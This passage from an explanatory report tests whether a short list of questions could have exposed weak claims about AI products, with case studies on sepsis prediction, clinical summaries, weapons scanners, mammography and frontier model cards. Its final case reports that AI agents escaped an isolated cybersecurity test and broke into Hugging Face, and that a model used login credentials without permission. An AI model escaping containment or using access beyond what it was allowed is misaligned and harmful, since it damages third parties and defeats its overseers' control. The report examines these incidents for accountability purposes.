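6. **Outside check:** Who else has checked, and what did they see?

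The asker may use only what an outsider could have learned before the outcome, but this rule is hard to keep. In an experiment reported in *Hindsight ≠ Foresight* (1975), the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff gave people an account of an obscure nineteenth-century war and told some of them how it had ended. Those who were told rated that ending as more likely than the others did, even when he asked them to ignore what they had been told. Any list will therefore look better on old cases than it would have at the time, because someone who knows where the fault was also knows which question to press.

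### A sepsis alarm that missed two-thirds of cases

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and patients do better when doctors treat it early. Epic, which sells electronic health record software, added a model to warn staff which patients were at risk. Epic reported that the model had an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83. The AUC is the chance that the model gives a randomly chosen patient with sepsis a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it, so 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect.

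Andrew Wong and colleagues at the University of Michigan checked the model on 38,455 stays at their own hospital and reported an AUC of 0.63 in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (2021). At the alert level they studied, the model missed 1,709 of 2,552 sepsis cases (67%), although it raised an alert in 18% of all stays. Only about one alert in eight was for a patient with sepsis.

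Some hospitals got different results from Michigan's. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that outside evaluations of this first version produced AUCs from 0.47, worse than chance, to 0.83. Some hospitals got the performance Epic had reported, but a buyer couldn't tell in advance whether theirs would be one of them.

Suppose a hospital manager had asked the six questions in 2020. The model's purpose was clear and matched the job. The manager would have had a mild doubt about the data, because Epic had developed the model on records from three health systems and gave every hospital the same formula. (Hospitals train the second version, released in November 2022, on their own records, according to *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*.) The model was proprietary, and outsiders had published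 little about it. But all this was also true of many other hospital algorithms, including good ones.

The question about the test, "How did the model do on our patients?", would have exposed the problem. Epic couldn't answer that for a new customer, but the hospital could have run the model for a few months without showing anyone the alerts, then compared the alerts with the patients' charts. Few hospitals seem to have done this. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* notes that health systems commonly adopt such tools without checking them internally.

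The manager should also have asked how many alerts nurses would get for each real case, because the AUC doesn't show this. Researchers tested the second version on 227,091 hospital stays in four health systems. They found that most alerts were false and that staff would receive a great many, even though the AUC of 0.82 to 0.92 sounds excellent.

### An error rate below one in 100,000

Pieces Technologies, a Dallas company, sells software that drafts summaries of hospital patients' care. It advertised a "severe hallucination rate" of less than 1 per 100,000, according to Kelley Drye's *The Eyes of Texas are on AI*. A hallucination here is an incorrect or misleading output. Fierce Healthcare's *Texas attorney general, Pieces Technologies settle allegations of inaccurate generative AI advertising* reports that at least four major Texas hospitals used the software and that it had written more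 than 5.4 million summaries.

The Texas attorney general thought the advertised rate was probably inaccurate, and announced a settlement with Pieces on 18 September 2024 (date from WilmerHale's *Texas Attorney General’s Office Reaches Settlement with AI Company Over Deceptive Claims*, 2024). Pieces told HIPAA Journal that it "vigorously denies any wrongdoing" and believed it had stated the rate accurately. No court ruled on the dispute, and the true error rate could still be as low as Pieces said.

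The questions about purpose and data would probably have raised no concerns, since hospitals were using the software for the job it was built for. The question about testing would have raised concerns, and the asker needed only arithmetic to use it. To show a severe error rate below 1 in 100,000, by the 3/*n* rule from the permit chatbot's trial, reviewers would have to check about 300,000 summaries against patients' charts and find no severe errors. At five minutes each, that is 25,000 hours, or more than twelve years' work for one person. Software could do the checking faster, but then Pieces would have to show how many severe errors the checking software missed.

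A buyer could therefore have asked, "How many summaries did someone check?" If the answer was 5,000, that would have been too few to support the claim, however carefully clinicians had read them.

The buyer would also have needed to ask, "Per 100,000 what?" If the rate counts statements and each summary contains 50 of them, as many as one summary in 2,000 could contain a severe error. Across 5.4 million summaries, that would be up to 2,700 with a severe error, compared with at most 54 if the rate counts summaries. The settlement addresses this ambiguity by requiring Pieces to disclose how it defines the metrics in its advertising, as Manatt's *Texas Attorney General Settles Deceptive Marketing Allegations Against Health Care AI Company* explains. According to Kelley Drye, Pieces can instead have an outside auditor substantiate the metrics.

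### A weapons scanner and a kitchen knife

Evolv sells walk-through scanners for the entrances of schools, stadiums and hospitals. More than 800 schools in 40 US states had them, according to the FTC, which acted against the company in 2024. The agency alleged that Evolv had falsely claimed the scanners could detect all weapons, ignore harmless belongings, screen people faster and more accurately than metal detectors, and cut labour costs by 70%.

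The scanners had missed weapons, including a seven-inch knife that someone then used in a school stabbing, and had stopped people carrying harmless items (ConsumerAffairs' *FTC sues Evolv over claims about its AI-powered security system*). The proposed settlement barred the company from making false claims about detection and let certain schools cancel contracts signed between April 2022 and June 2023.

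A head teacher could have learned a lot by asking what Evolv's scanner physically detects. EFF, a digital-rights group, quotes the FTC's complaint that "the only things that Express scanners detect are metallic". If so, the scanner can't detect every weapon, and a metal laptop may set it off. But Evolv insisted in public that its product was not a metal detector, so a head teacher who asked might have received a confident and misleading answer.

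The test question was harder to evade, because the school could run the test itself. One missed kitchen knife would disprove a claim about "all weapons". The head teacher would also have needed to count false alarms at the same setting, since a more sensitive scanner catches more knives but stops more lunch boxes. Hunterbrook's *Schools Stick With Evolv After FTC Action* reports that Evolv claimed to process up to 3,600 people an hour, or one a second. If the scanner stopped one pupil in ten at that rate, staff would have to search six bags a minute, so the promised saving on labour looks doubtful.

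From November 2022, it was enough to ask who else had checked the company's claims. That month the BBC reported on private tests in which the scanner missed large knives in 42% of 24 walk-throughs. A school that searched for the company's name before signing in early 2023 could have found the story, but one that signed in April 2022 would have had to test the scanner with a knife itself.

### A claim that held up

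Checking the six questions for false alarms requires trying them on a claim that later evidence supported, because a list that led people to doubt every claim would also have flagged the claims from Epic, Pieces and Evolv.

In Swedish breast screening, two radiologists normally read every mammogram. The MASAI trial randomly assigned women to that system or to one supported by Transpara, a program from ScreenPoint Medical. Transpara gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10. Two radiologists read the examinations that scored 10 and one radiologist read the rest, with the program's help. The claim was that screening this way would be at least as safe as standard screening and take less work.

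*Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews the trial's three analyses. The first, of about 80,000 women, found no sign that fewer cancers were being caught. In the full trial of 105,934 women, screening detected 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women in the AI-supported group and 5.0 in the other group, while the radiologists' reading workload fell by 44%.

The latest analysis covers interval cancers, which appear between screenings and may be ones the radiologists missed. There were 1.55 per 1,000 women screened with AI support and 1.76 per 1,000 screened without it. That is 12% fewer, though the result is compatible with anything from 35% fewer to 18% more. Screening with AI also caught a larger share of all cancers (80.5% against 73.8%) and was equally good at clearing healthy women.

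Suppose a health official had asked the six questions in early 2021, before any of this was known. The purpose was clear, and regulators had cleared the software. The best local evidence came from Lång, Hofvind and colleagues (2021), who ran the program on the earlier mammograms of 429 women in southern Sweden who were later diagnosed with interval cancer (*Can artificial intelligence reduce the interval cancer rate in mammography screening?*). The program gave the top score and marked the right spot for 83 of the women, so in principle screening might have caught about 19% of these cancers. One of the study's four authors worked for ScreenPoint.

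The official should have flagged the claim. The study used old images of women who all turned out to have cancer, so it couldn't show how often the program would raise the alarm about healthy women. It also didn't show what radiologists would do with the program's advice, or what would happen when a radiologist read the images alone. The test was too narrow for the claim, the same fault Salaudeen and colleagues find in broad claims about AI reasoning.

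This flag would not have been a false alarm, because the evidence for the claim was weak in 2021, even though the claim turned out to be true. A narrower claim, that the program can find some cancers radiologists missed on old images, would probably have passed.

Still, an official who rejected the software because of the flag would have turned down something that found more cancers with less work. Sweden responded to the same uncertainty by running a trial. An official with less money could have waited for the results, though women screened in the meantime would have missed any benefit the software offered.

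Asking the questions would still reveal gaps. Sánchez points out that none of the analyses measured overdiagnosis (the detection of cancers that would never have caused trouble) or deaths from breast cancer. An expert panel in *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* is more optimistic about overdiagnosis, because most of the additional cancers were small, invasive ones that had not spread to the lymph nodes.

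The software has also changed since the MASAI trial, which used version 1.7. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* compares that version with version 2.1 on Norwegian mammograms. The newer version gave the top score to 93.5% of the cancers found at screening, up from 87.1%, but did no better on interval cancers. A hospital that buys the software today will probably get a good product, but not the version tested in the trial.

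### A missing model card

Claims about frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI systems, are harder to follow to an outcome. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 without a model card. *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report* (Nolan and Kahn, 2025) described this as an apparent breach of promises Google made to the US government and at international summits. Transformer's *Google breaks its promises* reported that the launch announcement didn't mention safety, and contrasted Google with three rivals that had published comparable documents with their models.

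Anyone could have caught this with the document question, because the answer was plainly no. Public complaints followed and put pressure on Google, which published a card on 16 April, about three weeks after the release.

But the asker would have learned very little about the model. The card could have been missing because Google had found something alarming, or because it had tested the model thoroughly and was slow to write up the results. The card didn't settle much when it arrived, either. *Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro* (Kahn and Nolan, 2025) reports that an AI governance expert called it "meager". Google said in its *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025) that a detailed technical report would come only after the 2.5 series became generally available.

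British lawmakers were still complaining in August, and Google replied that outside testers, including the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), had checked the model (Fortune's *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of breach of trust* (2025)). A reporter who had asked in March who outside Google had checked the model might have got that reply then, and could have followed up by asking what UK AISI had found.

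Outsiders can use the document question to check whether a developer has kept a promise to publish, even if the answer doesn't help them detect an unsafe model. In this case, they could see that Google hadn't published what it had promised. The complaints may also have led Google to publish model cards sooner. Google DeepMind's *Model cards* page dates the card for Gemini 3 Pro to 18 November 2025, the day the model launched.

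### The agents that were supposed to be isolated

OpenAI did publish its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) on time. The document is about 80 pages long and is dated 9 July 2026. By then, some of OpenAI's AI agents, while taking a cybersecurity test in a supposedly isolated environment, had begun the activity that ended in the break-in at Hugging Face. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that the core of the attack began on 8 July and that the attack peaked from 11 to 13 July.

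An outsider checking how well OpenAI contained its models could have found the card's passage on security, but it was about stopping people from stealing the models or customer data. In it, OpenAI wrote that it relied on "access control, infrastructure hardening, egress controls, and monitoring" (egress controls limit what can leave a network). OpenAI (2026) made its clearest claim of isolation on 21 July, after the break-in, when it described its tests as running in "a highly isolated environment". California alleges in its lawsuit that the company had given the public similar assurances earlier, which OpenAI disputes.

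OpenAI was fairly candid in the card about other problems. It reported that GPT-5.6 Sol, the most capable of the three models covered, went beyond what users intended more often than its predecessor did, though still rarely. In one case the model had found and used login credentials without permission to finish a job. OpenAI also disclosed that UK AISI had found ways around the cybersecurity safeguards in every round of testing, often within hours. A sharp legislator might have read this and asked what such a model would do if it got stuck in a hacking test, though that question is easy to think of in hindsight.

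The card would also have misled anyone who took it to cover everything OpenAI was running. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the main driver of the break-in was an unreleased research model, and that GPT-5.6 Sol was also involved. OpenAI had deliberately run the test without the safeguards it uses in its public products. So the break-in doesn't directly refute the card's claim that Sol, in tests, could not carry out a complete attack on a well-defended target by itself. Asking whether the document covered the system would have helped only if the asker knew that the other model existed.

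No list of questions would have led a non-specialist to one part of the fault, a flaw in outside software that nobody at OpenAI knew about either.

Axios reports that an internal OpenAI team had seen agents reaching the internet without permission about a month before a monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June. The staff on duty decided they didn't need to stop the test. Suppose a legislator had asked a specific version of the harm question on 1 July: "Has an agent ever got out of a test environment, who noticed, and what did they do?" A full and honest answer would have shown that OpenAI's isolation was already failing.

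The legislator probably would not have got one. The person replying for OpenAI might not have heard about a decision by the staff on duty. OpenAI didn't learn that its agents had broken into Hugging Face until a week after it happened, and by then Hugging Face had disclosed the attack. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a separate internal scare, in which the company paused access to a long-running model after seeing failures that its tests had missed. But OpenAI did not publish that post until 20 July.

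Outside evaluators had also tested the model, but the safeguard tests described in the card checked whether users could get harmful help from it. METR and Redwood Research examined the agents' behaviour only after the break-in, at OpenAI's request. An evaluator who could read the incident records in June would have been much more likely to spot the problem than a legislator with a question list, if the evaluator had examined the test environment as well as the model.

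### The six cases together

In the table, "strong" means the question would have given a non-specialist a specific reason to think the evidence offered didn't support the claim. "Some" means it would have given them a reason to ask more, but one that would also apply to many sound products.

| Case | Purpose | Data | Harm | Document | Test | Outside check | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
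| Epic sepsis model | None | Some | Some | Some | Strong, after a local trial | Some | Missed 67% of cases at Michigan |
| Pieces summaries | None | None | Some | Some | Strong | Some | Texas doubted the rate; Pieces stands by it |
| Evolv scanners | Strong, if answered truthfully | None | Some | Some | Strong | Strong from November 2022 | FTC alleged deception; settlement |
| AI-supported screening, early 2021 | None | None | Some | None | Strong | Some | Held up in a randomised trial |
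| Gemini 2.5 Pro at release | Some | Some | Some | Strong | Some | Some | Card came three weeks late; safety not settled |
| OpenAI's test isolation | None | None | Strong, if answered fully | Some | Some | Some | Agents broke into Hugging Face |

Someone who didn't know how the cases ended might well change several "strong" marks to "some". Two of the marks also depend on the company answering honestly when doing so would have lost it a sale or embarrassed it.

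The cases show that people without technical training can find real faults with a short list of questions. The test question worked best, in ordinary forms like "How many did you check?" and "May we try it with a knife?" It worked on claims that included a number or the word "all", which gave the asker something to compare with the test. It worked much less well on "isolated", because an outsider could not count anything or try it out.

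The cases can't show how often a list works. Three of the six were included because a claim was publicly challenged, and such claims may have unusually visible faults. Regulators, for example, have good reason to pick cases they can prove. Nobody knows how many weak claims from the same years went unnoticed because their faults were harder to see.

The sample is also far too small to estimate a hit rate. A list that catches only 37% of weak claims would still catch three out of three about one time in 20. There is even less evidence about the false-alarm rate, because the only claim chosen for having held up was weak when the asker would have seen it.
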